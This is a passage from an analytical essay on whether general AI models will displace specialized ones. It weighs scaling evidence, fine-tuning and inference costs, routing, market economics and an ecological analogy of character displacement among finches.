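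At least one major developer decided to split a general model. Alibaba's first Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, could either reason at length before answering or answer directly. In July 2025 the Qwen team announced that it would stop combining the two modes and train separate models to get the best quality. The team evidently thought that combining them lowered quality, but it didn't say in the announcement whether the cause was limited storage, conflicting updates or a poor division of training. Kimi K3's developers later took the opposite approach. According to Gao and colleagues, they trained one model from nine teacher models that differ both in subject and in how much reasoning they do.

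## Does scaling close the gap between general and specialized systems?

The merging experiments suggest that one network can hold several skills with little loss, but most of them used networks with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and companies sell much larger ones. If breadth costs less as models grow, a general model could eventually become best at everything. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, defines the quantity at issue as

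Δ(N) = L_general(N) − L_specialized(N)

where N is the scale of the model or its training data and each L is a loss on the specialist's task. When Δ(N) is positive, the specialized system does better. Scaling closes the gap if Δ(N) falls to zero or below as N grows.

### Why a falling loss is not enough

Research on scaling usually reports how one kind of model improves. A general model's falling loss doesn't show whether the gap Δ(N) is shrinking, because a specialized system may improve over the same range. This invented example compares the same improving general model with three different specialists.

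| Scale | General model's loss | Loss of specialist A | Δ with A | Loss of specialist B | Δ with B | Loss of specialist C | Δ with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Δ(N) can also shrink while the specialist keeps its full advantage in compute. Suppose both losses halve whenever compute rises sixteenfold, and the specialist's loss is half the general model's at equal compute. If the general model's loss goes from 8 to 4 to 2, the specialist's goes from 4 to 2 to 1, so Δ falls from 4 to 1. But the general model still needs 16 times as much compute as the specialist to reach any given loss. Buyers may therefore stop noticing the difference in quality long before the general model can match the specialist with the same compute.

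Rezaee's search found no studies that scaled a language model alongside a specialist designed for the structure of the task and measured the gap between them. The closest precedent is *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024), which trained two kinds of network to predict the motion of colliding objects in simulated physics. One was a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The other was equivariant, which means that when the whole scene is rotated, the network's prediction rotates with it. A standard transformer has to learn this symmetry from examples.

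At every training budget from 10^16 to 10^19 operations, the equivariant network had a lower error than the standard network by a similar factor. As in the sixteenfold example, the absolute gap shrank but the specialist's advantage in compute persisted. When Brehmer and colleagues fixed the compute and varied the amount of data, the standard network needed more examples to match the equivariant one. It largely caught up once they added rotated and shifted copies of the scenes and trained it for enough passes over the data.

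The result also depends on how researchers measure scale. The equivariant network uses about 61 operations per parameter for each token, compared with 6 for the standard one, so with equal parameters it would need about ten times the compute per token. Even networks with the same nominal compute sometimes differed tenfold in training time. Neither network was a general model, because each learned only this one task. The experiment measures the value of building a task's structure into a network, which is only one advantage a specialist can have.

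### General models that overtook specialists

The case that scaling closes the gap rests mostly on general models that have beaten well-known specialized ones. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained mainly on financial documents. According to Hasan and colleagues, it was more accurate on financial tasks than earlier general models, but GPT-4 then outperformed it. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but outsiders estimate it was roughly a hundred times BloombergGPT's.

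There was a similar case in medicine the same year. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine, scored 86.5 percent on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft then got 90.2 percent from GPT-4 without any medical tuning. Neither Google nor OpenAI had published its model's training compute, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the two companies had used similar amounts. For each question, the Microsoft team's software also helped GPT-4 by adding similar solved questions to the prompt and combining several of the model's answers.

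OpenAI's 2025 paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* compares a specialized model, o1-ioi, with a later general one, o3. OpenAI made o1-ioi by giving its general model o1 extra training in programming and adding hand-designed procedures for choosing which answers to submit. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, o1-ioi scored 213 points under the usual limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362, just enough for a gold medal. o3 scored 396 under the usual limit and without the hand-designed procedures. This shows how quickly a new general model can make a specialist obsolete, but o3 also had more training than o1, so the comparison doesn't show which approach works better for the same amount of training. OpenAI didn't report how o3 would have done with the same tailoring.

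Newer general models score near the maximum on some tests. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a general model released in September 2026, claims 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A specialist could beat that score by at most two points, so this test can't show a large gap, though the gap could still be large on harder problems. OpenAI also claims leading results in software engineering, but establishing Δ(N) requires comparing the general model with a specialist of known budget.

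Specialized models have also matched much larger general ones. *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues, 2025) cites Code Llama, which Meta made by training its general Llama 2 models further on 500 billion tokens, mostly computer code. The 7-billion-parameter version matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at programming. It used about an eighth as much training compute, including its general training.

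These wins don't establish how Δ(N) changes, because a large enough budget can hide a trade-off. They do show that a specialist can lose its lead within a year or two if its owner can't afford to rebuild it on a newer general model.

### Equal compute at four sizes

Malaquias Junior and colleagues then compared general and specialized training with equal compute. They expected specialization to matter less in larger models, which have more room for both general and specialist knowledge. They trained copies of four general Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on Portuguese web pages. One copy of each model was trained for a single pass over the whole collection of about 58 billion tokens. Three others were each trained with the same compute for about seven passes over 8.4 billion tokens selected for law, medicine or accounting.

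The researchers then tested the models on Brazilian professional exams and measured the probability each gave to the right answer. The specialized models did better in their own subjects at every size. In law the gap showed no clear trend as the models grew, while in medicine and accounting it seemed to widen. The general models did better on exams in other subjects, which suggests that the filters had selected relevant text and not just better text. With equal compute, a gain in one subject therefore came at the expense of others.

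In law, the compute advantage of specialized models grew with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, the general model needed 1.6 times as much compute to reach its best result as the specialist needed to reach its own. At 14 billion, it needed 4.3 times as much. The general model never matched the specialist in the experiment, so these ratios don't measure how much compute that would take.

The ratio rose almost entirely because the larger specialist peaked earlier. It did best after 12.6 billion tokens, or one and a half passes through the legal text, while the smallest specialist needed 33.6 billion, or four passes. Judging from the ratios, the general models at both sizes peaked after about 54 billion tokens, near the end of their training. The larger specialist may have learned more from each pass, as Malaquias Junior and colleagues conclude. It may also have run out of useful legal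 text sooner, in which case a larger training budget would help the general model more than the specialist.

The experiment therefore shows no sign of the gap closing between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, but it covers only four sizes and one collection of web pages. All the specialists began as general Qwen2.5 models, whose original training used about 18 trillion tokens, some 300 times as many as the further training. The results favour tailoring an existing general model over giving it more general training, but they don't show that a specialist built from scratch would do better.

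### Medical models against larger general ones

In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether a smaller model with medical training could replace a larger general one. They trained eight Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on German medical text and compared each with the next larger general model in its family. On multiple-choice medical questions, the two smallest Qwen3 models reached about 85 percent of their larger counterparts' accuracy, and the two largest reached more than 92.5 percent.

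Specialists seem to catch up as they grow, but the relative size difference between the compared models also shrinks. The 0.6-billion-parameter model was compared with one almost three times its size, while the 8-billion-parameter model was compared with one less than twice its size. These comparisons don't measure Δ(N), which requires both systems to have the same scale.

Doll and colleagues also had another AI model judge longer answers to medical questions. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score against the general 14-billion-parameter model from 0.26 to 0.46, where 0.5 would be a tie. Some of that gain was in style. Judge scores reached 90 percent of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion training tokens, but multiple-choice accuracy took 3.5 billion. A model could therefore learn the style of a medical answer before the medical knowledge, although the difference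 in timing was not statistically significant.

Comparing each model with its own earlier version better shows how the benefit of specialization changes with size. The largest Qwen2.5 model had the greatest relative gain in accuracy in its family, but among the Qwen3 models the smallest gained the most. Qwen3 is newer, and its larger models may already have learned most of what the German text could add.

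The gain in the judge's preferences per unit of training compute fell more than tenfold between small and large models in both families. For Qwen2.5, this is mostly because larger models take more compute to train. The 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 times as much compute per token as the smallest one, and its gain per unit of compute was about 13 times lower, so the gain itself was roughly the same size. For Qwen3, the gain itself shrank by around 40 percent between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter model was slightly worse after training than before.

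### Tables, forecasts and proteins

The specialists in these medical and legal experiments differ from general models only in what they learned. Other specialists have architectures that reflect the structure of their data. A graph neural network, for example, gives the same answer regardless of the order in which a graph's points and connections are listed. Rezaee reviewed 186 papers to compare language models with these specialized architectures on nine kinds of data, including tables, graphs, time series, images and protein structures, and found no evidence that language models have generally replaced them.

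Language models competed well with specialized systems in some conditions. With only a handful of labelled examples, they can use knowledge from their training to interpret a table. As the number of examples grows, methods that combine many simple decision trees overtake them at much lower cost. Language models also did well at filling gaps in databases of facts, but they had written descriptions of the people and things in the database, which the specialized systems lacked.

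Rezaee's best evidence against replacement comes from forecasting. Tan and colleagues took three forecasting systems based on language models and removed or replaced the language model in each. Across thirteen datasets, the simpler systems usually did better and took as little as a thousandth of the time to train and run. Shuffling the past values barely changed the original systems' forecasts, so those systems made little use of the values' order. The language models apparently contributed almost nothing, though the result covers only these three designs.

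The review is a preprint by a single author, who also chose which papers to include. About 40 percent of its references had no confirmed peer-reviewed publication. Coverage is uneven, with only two references on protein structure and one on code in the comparison. The lack of a study measuring Δ(N) leaves the claim that scaling closes the gap without direct support, but it doesn't show that the gap persists.

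Rezaee also defines replacement narrowly, requiring a language model to do the computation itself from text. If the model writes a program that calls a forecasting tool, Rezaee credits the tool. Premise 1 doesn't require this distinction, because a buyer who gets a good forecast from a general AI service has no need to buy another one, whichever component produced it. The review also describes TabPFN, a model that has no language component but is a generalist across tables and time series. It learned from a large number of artificial tables and beat specialized tree methods on small datasets, and researchers have adapted it to forecasting.

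Work on proteins gives mixed evidence. Brehmer and colleagues note that a prominent protein-folding system published in 2024 did not use equivariance because its developers found no benefit from it. The developers instead trained a more ordinary network on rotated copies of their data. Scale and data had replaced one specialized component, but the system still specialized in biological molecules. Rezaee reports that researchers who trained language models on protein sequences found that sequences alone were not enough. Two groups independently added information about the proteins' three-dimensional shapes.

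### Specialization outside the model

Rezaee concludes that specialization has moved to other parts of AI systems. The protein model SaProt includes shape information in its vocabulary as extra tokens. Researchers working with tables added a component that tracks how entries relate, and chemists connected language models to software that handles the rings and branches of molecules. These groups had no authors or institutions in common, so Rezaee takes the repeated pattern as a sign that language models share a real limitation. However, looking for examples of the pattern could make it seem more common than it is.

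The software around a model can greatly change its performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to work out by acting. To play, an AI model needs a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and manages what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the same model in September 2026.

| Harness | What carries over during a game | Score | Cost |
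|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes the model chooses to keep | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | The model's reasoning, with condensed versions of long histories | 99.9% | $19,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that switching Astra from the standard harness to an adapter raised its score by 37 points and lowered the cost. With its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter, 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort. When both harnesses completed the same game at the same effort, the adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens.

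These scores are often a poor guide to differences between models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar improvement in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the new settings, it scored 38.3 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score had been 7.8 percent, but that figure probably comes from a different set of games, since OpenAI reports only a tripling.

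But the adapter is weak evidence that specialization has moved into software. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objects only to harnesses built for the benchmark, not to general settings that all of a provider's customers can use. GPT-5.6 Sol benefited from settings that preserve reasoning and condense long histories, which would be useful in many long tasks. By this standard, Astra's higher score came from better general-purpose memory. The adapter is specialized only in that it suits one company's models.

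A chemistry program is useful for chemistry and little else. If general models rely on many such tools, specialized systems will remain in use as components. Whether they also compete with general models depends partly on who makes them. An independent company could sell its chemistry program to every AI developer, but a developer could also build its own and include it in a general service. Astra could even develop some specialized methods itself. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote the rules of each unfamiliar game as logical statements and invented a shorthand to keep track of them.

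### Specializing for one question at a time

A general model can also become a temporary specialist through test-time training, which adjusts the model for each new question and then discards the changes. Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Specialization after Generalization*, studied a version that uses no new information. For each new passage of text, they found 50 similar passages in an existing training collection, trained the model for one step on each and then tested it on the new passage. This training adjusted only about 1 percent of the model's parameters.

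They attribute the benefit to limited capacity. In their account, a model can't represent everything it has learned with full precision, so brief extra training improves the knowledge relevant to the current question at the expense of everything else. They tested this on images by adjusting only the last layer of a network. The table shows the percentage of images each version labelled correctly.

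| Images | One general classifier | A separate adjustment for each image | Ten of the adjusted classifiers, each used on all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.57 | 99.01 | 36.38 |
| Photographs | 78.33 | 79.39 | 77.04 |

The adjustments improved performance on the images they were made for and worsened it on the rest, severely for digits. This trade-off occurs within networks of fixed size. The gain in the middle column is how much the general classifier loses by handling every image with the same parameters.

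The benefit of test-time training shrank as models grew, on digits, photographs and text. This supports the view that scaling reduces how much performance a model loses by being general, at least over the range the researchers tested. The largest language model they adjusted had 7 billion parameters.

Their theory suggests why more parameters might not be enough. Suppose the world contains c concepts and a model represents them with d dimensions, where d is smaller than c. In a simplified case, the average error of a single general model is

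1 − d/c

With 512 dimensions and 4,096 concepts, the error is 0.875. It falls to zero if the model grows to 4,096 dimensions, but doubling both dimensions and concepts leaves it unchanged. A larger model therefore loses less by being general only if the number of concepts grows more slowly than the model. In the image experiments, training a fixed-size model on more data slightly widened the advantage of test-time training. Developers usually increase model size and data together, so the two effects could offset each other.

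Test-time training also makes it less certain that a lasting trade-off would support a market for separate specialists. Even if Δ(N) stays positive for any fixed set of parameters, a company could sell one general model that adjusts to each customer's question. The company would have to store and search a large collection of examples and do extra training for every answer. Hübotter and colleagues do not determine the model size and running budget at which this would be worthwhile.

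## Can specialists survive on cost if a general model is more capable?

A general model that beats every specialist in quality is still not best at everything if it costs more to use. Similarly, a weaker type in the bird model can survive if it needs less upkeep. Suppose a company wants to sort its incoming emails into ten categories. A small model sorts 97 percent of them correctly for a hundredth of a cent per email, and a large general model sorts 98 percent correctly for half a cent per email. The company may well choose the small model because of its lower price, so premise 1 doesn't rule out coexistence.

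### The case for small specialized models

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) makes this case for agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. It calls a model small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user. In 2025 that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

An agent tends to ask its model for the same few things, such as choosing a tool and writing a request to it in a fixed format, so most of a large model's abilities go unused. Belcak and colleagues estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning the smaller model takes only a few hours of chip time, and the agent's records of past requests can serve as the training examples. *Exstill* (2026), a paper that presents a chip for running language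 models, reports that Belcak and colleagues also studied three open-source agents and estimated that small models could handle 40 to 70 percent of the calls made to large ones.

Belcak and colleagues dispute the usual objection that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task, because the large model understands language and the world better. They argue that the scaling studies behind this claim hold the model's design constant and leave out fine-tuning, whereas a developer can pick a design that suits a small model and tune it until it is reliable enough. They add that agents break complicated jobs into steps so simple that broad understanding adds little, and that a small model is cheap enough to run for longer on each question.

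These answers show that the small model could be good enough, which is all it needs to survive on cost. They don't show that it would be better, since a developer could tune the large model too. The last answer also has a limit, because a model that costs a twentieth as much per token saves nothing if it needs twenty times as many tokens.

### Prices and accuracy in 2026

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) recorded the price of answering 3,076 multiple-choice medical questions with each of 12 models. Two of the models were versions of MedGemma, which Google specialized for medicine.

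| Model | Kind | Parameters | Correct answers | Cost per 1,000 correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | General | Undisclosed | 88.3% | $2.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General | Undisclosed | 87.9% | $3.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | General | 284 billion | 86.8% | $0.32 |
| MedGemma 27B | Medical | 27 billion | 84.7% | $7.69 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | General | 9 billion | 82.9% | $1.09 |
| MedGemma 4B | Medical | 4 billion | 78.1% | $3.26 |

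DeepSeek V4 Flash was more accurate and cheaper than both medical models. It also cost less than the much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B, partly because it used 6 million tokens to Qwen's 17.6 million, at about the same price per token. Like Solar Open 2, DeepSeek V4 Flash uses only some of its parameters (13 billion) for each token, which keeps it cheap to run.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to MedGemma. Nananukul and Kejriwal had to buy access to it from a different company, so its price may not reflect what it costs to run. It was also almost a year older than DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the 27-billion-parameter version still outscored two general models with 400 and 675 billion parameters. But it did worse without the answer choices, getting about 49 percent right at $1.23 per thousand correct answers, while DeepSeek V4 Flash got about 59 percent right at $0.43.

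Results that favour specialists come mostly from their own developers. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) reports that an agent built on a medical model with 7 billion parameters cost 0.72 cents per case, compared with 1.10 cents for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.28 cents for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A clinic with 10,000 cases a year would save $38 to $56 annually.

*Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026) reports that a tuned model with 8 billion parameters matched leading general models at labelling transcripts and cost 46 to 76 percent less. But for one label it output "pass" in all 53 test cases, so it had not learned to recognise failures.

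### When tuning a specialist pays

A specialist that costs less per query still has to earn back what its owner spent on making it. As an illustration, suppose that tuning a model costs $50,000, that the tuned model costs 0.2 cents per query to run, and that a general model charges 0.6 cents. The specialist saves 0.4 cents a query, so it pays for itself after

$50,000 / $0.004 = 12.5 million queries

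At a million queries a month, this takes about a year. The general model's price may fall before then.

| What happens to costs | When the specialist pays for itself |
|---|---|
| Neither changes | After 12.5 months |
| The general model's price drops to 0.3 cents after six months | After 32 months |
| The general model's price drops to 0.2 cents after six months | Never, with $26,000 still to recover |
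| The general model's price halves steadily every year | Never, because total savings peak at about $31,000 after 19 months |
| Both costs halve steadily every year | After about 22 months |

Halving every year is roughly the historical rate. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) reports that OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 and $1 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a much better model, in 2026. That is a sixtyfold drop in six years. Some of the causes, such as better chips, also make specialists cheaper to run, so the last row may be more realistic than the one above it.

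The specialist's lead in quality can shrink as well. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) discusses ConfliBERT, a model pretrained on texts about political conflict. Newer general models have also learned from a lot of text about conflict, and from hundreds of times as much text overall as the general model ConfliBERT originally improved on. Pretraining on one subject therefore adds less than it used to but still costs a lot, while fine-tuning a general model keeps getting more effective.

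Fine-tuning can also cost far less than $50,000. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) puts the data and compute for tuning an 8-billion-parameter model at $50 to $80, a cost recovered within 500 conversations. At that price, a fall in the general model's price next year hardly affects the decision to fine-tune. But the estimate excludes the pay of whoever does the tuning.

Idle hardware is often a larger expense. The transcript labeller's chip cost $134 a day however many transcripts arrived. At 10,000 a day, it saved $3,480 a month compared with GPT-4o, which implies that GPT-4o cost about 2.5 cents per transcript. Below about 5,400 transcripts a day, GPT-4o would have been cheaper. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) also accounts for idle time and finds that running Mixtral, an open model that companies can run themselves, costs less than the cheaper commercial services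 only above 1.5 to 2 requests a second, or at least 130,000 a day. At a million tokens a day, a computer with a high-end consumer graphics card would take 8,772 days, or 24 years, to pay for itself, according to *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

Large users can save a lot by running models on their own hardware. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) estimates that a conversational assistant handling around ten million exchanges a year would cost about $6 million with a commercial provider and about $200,000 on the company's own hardware. The estimate compares hardware costs with list prices and leaves out engineers' pay, so it doesn't isolate the value of specialization.

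Belcak and colleagues concede that a provider serving one general model to everyone can keep its chips busy more easily than the owner of a specialist can, and that it spreads the cost of skilled staff over more customers. They think falling set-up costs and better software for sharing chips will weaken these advantages, but they accept that the question is unsettled and the answer varies from case to case.

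### Comparative advantage on shared chips

Some people expect weaker AI systems to stay in use because of comparative advantage, a principle economists use to explain trade. A country that is worse at making everything can still gain by making what it is least bad at and trading for the rest. By analogy, a specialist model that is worse than a general model at every task might still be used.

Suppose that in an hour on one chip, a general model can do 12 coding tasks or 6 translations, and a specialist can do 2 coding tasks or 4 translations. The general model is faster at both. But each translation displaces two coding tasks on the general model and only half a coding task on the specialist, so the specialist has a comparative advantage in translation. The table shows what two chips can produce in an hour if customers want five translations and as much coding as possible.

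| Arrangement | Translations | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Each model has its own chip and divides its time equally | 5 | 7 |
| Each model has its own chip and the specialist only translates | 5 | 10 |
| The general model runs on both chips | 5 | 14 |

If each model is tied to its own chip, the second arrangement is best, and it uses both models. If either chip can run either model, the third is better. The general model can produce six translations an hour on the same chip where the specialist produces four, so the specialist goes unused.

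Comparative advantage protects people and countries because they have resources that a more productive rival can't take over. A slow translator has eight working hours a day, and a faster translator can't use them. A specialized model has no chips of its own, and a general model can run as many copies as there are chips. A chip shortage doesn't help the specialist, since it needs the same chips. To win work on shared chips, the specialist needs what economists call an absolute advantage, which here means doing more work per unit of compute than the general model at the quality customers want.

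Small models may have this kind of advantage, because a chip can generate many more tokens per hour when running one. Belcak and colleagues' argument is therefore sound in form, and comparative advantage does not strengthen it.

Some chips can run only certain models. A phone, for example, can't hold a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Nananukul and Kejriwal note that hospitals generally can't let patient records leave their control, so doctors can often use only models small enough to run on the hospital's own computers. But a small specialized model still has to compete with other models of its size, many of which are general.

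The owner of the general model may also charge more than the model costs to run. Suppose that, when a chip-hour costs $6, translating a document costs $1 with the general model and $1.50 with the specialist. If the general model's owner charges $2, the specialist can undercut it. But the owner can lower its price below $1.50 at any time and still make a profit.

### Routing queries to cheaper models

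A buyer who has many kinds of query but wants to use only one model has to choose it by average performance, which favours a generalist. Routing instead sends each query to the cheapest model likely to answer it adequately, so a specialist has to be good only at the queries it receives.

Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, calculate how much this can save. If an expensive model costs ρ times as much per query as a cheap one, and a share φ of queries needs it, routing divides the total cost by

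R = ρ / (φρ + 1 − φ)

If a general model costs 25 times as much per token as a specialist (ρ = 25) and handles only the hardest 5 percent of queries (φ = 5 percent), costs are lower by a factor of 11.4 than if it handled every query. If it handles only the hardest 2 percent, they are lower by a factor of 16.9. But hard queries are often long. If each of the hardest 2 percent uses 100 times as many tokens as each of the others, costs are lower by a factor of only 1.46.

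The router also has to identify which queries are hard. Suppose the cheap model answers 90 percent of queries correctly, the expensive one answers 99 percent correctly, and the buyer wants 98 percent. A router that can't distinguish hard queries from easy ones has to send 89 percent of them to the expensive model, so the buyer saves little.

Actual routers save less than these examples suggest they could. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested routers on a pool of 13 leading models. The best router matched the accuracy of GPT-5, the strongest single model, at up to 31.7 percent lower cost. Several others failed to match it at any price, including a commercial router that chose from its own pool of models. Kaliaperumal compared six leading models on 14 benchmarks. Choosing the cheapest model within one point of the best on each benchmark cost only 5 percent less than always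 choosing the best.

Li and colleagues also tested routers on 20 small models of similar size but different strengths. On questions that at most three of the models could answer, two of the best routers picked a model with the right answer only about 24 percent of the time. A specialist would be most valuable on these questions, but it can't earn anything from them if the router sends them to other models.

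A developer who knows what each request is for doesn't need to predict its difficulty. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) describes a home-automation agent that makes five types of request. One type, which includes a long list of everything the system controls, accounted for about 81 percent of spending on commercial models. These requests were long but easy enough for a mid-sized model on local hardware, so moving them there removes most of that spending.

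Routing creates a use for cheap models, but they don't have to be specialized. The local models in the home-automation system included small versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, both general-purpose models.

A low price today doesn't guarantee a lasting niche either. In *ComplexityNet*, Bae, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained a router to divide simple programming tasks between GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Code Llama 7B. They estimated that it saved 90 percent of compute, though they tested it on only 36 tasks. They suggested that older, smaller models might survive in an "ecological niche", as species other than the largest do. At the time, Code Llama 7B cost 20 cents per million tokens and GPT-3.5 cost $2. Demand for cheap answers lasted, but a newer general model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, could meet it for less than either, at about 14 cents in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test.

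### Cheap models from general developers

The developer of a large general model can distill it into small, cheap versions and sell those to the customers that specialists depend on. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, noted that the leading companies already sold smaller models alongside their best ones. A general service can also include its own router, as OpenAI's GPT-5 did at release, according to Li and colleagues.

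GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model, shows how quickly a developer can do this. It came out eleven weeks after GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, at a fifth of the price per token. On the 23 benchmarks for which OpenAI published scores for both, Luna scored higher on nine and lower on 14. Kaliaperumal counts ten of the 23 as tests of agents or professional work, and Luna scored higher on seven of those. It was much worse at recalling details from long documents, scoring 41.3 percent against GPT-5.5's 81.5. For many of the repetitive jobs that Belcak and colleagues have in mind, a buyer could switch to Luna without tuning anything.

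A developer's own models can also displace one another. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 in three sizes, Luna, Terra and Sol. Kaliaperumal compared 15 combinations of size and reasoning effort and found that for every combination using Terra, the middle size, some setting of Luna or Sol was either better at no extra cost or as good for less.

Independent specialists have some protection because tuning a model for a particular business often requires records that only the business has, such as a hospital's treatment histories. But the hospital can also use those records to tune a general developer's model, so they strengthen the hospital's position more than the specialist developer's.

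Outsiders can also distil a general model by training on its answers. Vipra and Korinek cite research showing that such imitations handled common requests well but lacked the breadth and depth of the original. A specialist has little need for the breadth. The general model's developer still has better access, because it can use the model's full probabilities, as Upstage did when it merged its twelve specialists. An outsider may see only the text.

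Cheap specialized models could therefore survive even if independent companies that make them do not.

### Why few suppliers may survive

Training costs give large suppliers an advantage through economies of scale, meaning that a supplier's average cost falls as it sells more. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Spread over a billion queries, $100 million adds ten cents to the cost of each, compared with a tenth of a cent over 100 billion queries. Suppliers of general models also benefit from economies of scope, which make it cheaper for one company to serve several uses than for separate companies to serve one each. The same model can plan holidays and check code, so two groups of customers share the cost of one training run.

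Training a separate specialist for every use multiplies training costs. *Multimodality as Supervision* (2026) reports that vision models trained for one particular place could beat general ones that take four times as much compute to run. But each new place needs its own model, so the total training cost grows with the number of places. Seto and colleagues got the lowest losses from 64 specialized copies of a model but recommended 16, partly because 64 would be expensive to route between and maintain. Fixed costs like these limit how finely specialists can divide a market. In the break-even example, a specialist doesn't break even if it handles fewer than 12.5 million queries before it becomes obsolete.

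Vipra and Korinek conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning one supplier can serve it more cheaply than several. They also cite shortages of skilled staff and compute. They expect strong competition among less capable models, which are easier to build.

Openly released models weaken this conclusion for specialists. A company that fine-tunes one doesn't pay for its pretraining, so it benefits from economies of scope without serving a wide range of customers itself. Economies of scope may therefore limit how many companies pretrain large models more than they limit how many sell specialized ones. This depends on someone continuing to pay to train good models and give them away.

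In the early 1980s the economists Avner Shaked and John Sutton studied markets in which products differ only in quality and all buyers agree on which is better. They found that if higher quality mostly requires more spending on development and adds little to the cost of each unit, only a limited number of firms can survive, however large the market grows.

Suppose two models cost nothing to run, and buyers value a better answer at 1 to 2 cents extra, with their valuations spread evenly over that range. The better model's owner can charge 1 cent per answer and win every buyer, even if the other model is free. Charging 1.5 cents would lose half the buyers and bring in a quarter less money, so the owner keeps the price at 1 cent. The worse model's owner earns nothing and can't recover the development cost.

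The result changes if the better model costs more to run. If each of its answers costs 1.2 cents to produce and the other model's still cost nothing, the better model's owner can't profitably charge less than 1.2 cents. The fifth of buyers who value the better answer at less than that will choose the cheaper model. Whether a less capable model can survive in a market like this therefore depends on running costs, and the price of DeepSeek V4 Flash suggests that high capability need not raise them much.

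Shaked and Sutton's limit also requires buyers to agree on which model is better. If lawyers prefer one model and programmers prefer another at the same price, a large enough market can support both.

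## When do competitors diverge instead of one replacing the other?

In character displacement, competing species evolve to be less alike and so compete less. Sutskever expected something similar among AI companies. Whether competitors diverge depends on what one gains by becoming less like its rival, and on whether the rival can follow.

### How competition moves populations apart

Members of a species vary, and those most like a rival species lose the most food to it. If the less similar members leave more offspring and the difference is heritable, the next generation will resemble the rival less.

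Suppose that finches with different beaks live on small and large seeds. Each bird's abilities with the two kinds of seed add up to 1, and each bird needs an intake of 1 to replace itself. At first, the uneaten amount of each kind is 1, so every bird gets exactly the intake it needs. The table compares two rivals that might then arrive. One eats only large seeds and reduces the uneaten amount of them to 0.5. The other is twice as good as the best possible finch at eating both kinds and reduces the uneaten amount of each to 0.25.

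| Beak | Ability with small and large seeds | Intake before a rival arrives | Intake with a large-seed rival | Intake with a rival best at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Large | 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

With the large-seed rival, all the finches decline at first, but those with small beaks decline most slowly. As the population shrinks, small seeds become more plentiful. Small-beaked birds stop declining once the abundance of small seeds rises from 1 to about 1.06, while medium-beaked birds would need it to reach 1.5. The average beak therefore gets smaller, and the finches take fewer of the rival's seeds.

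If a rival is best at eating both foods, evolving a smaller beak brings no advantage, because the rival also eats the small seeds. Character displacement therefore requires a trade-off that makes the rival worse at using some of the resources.

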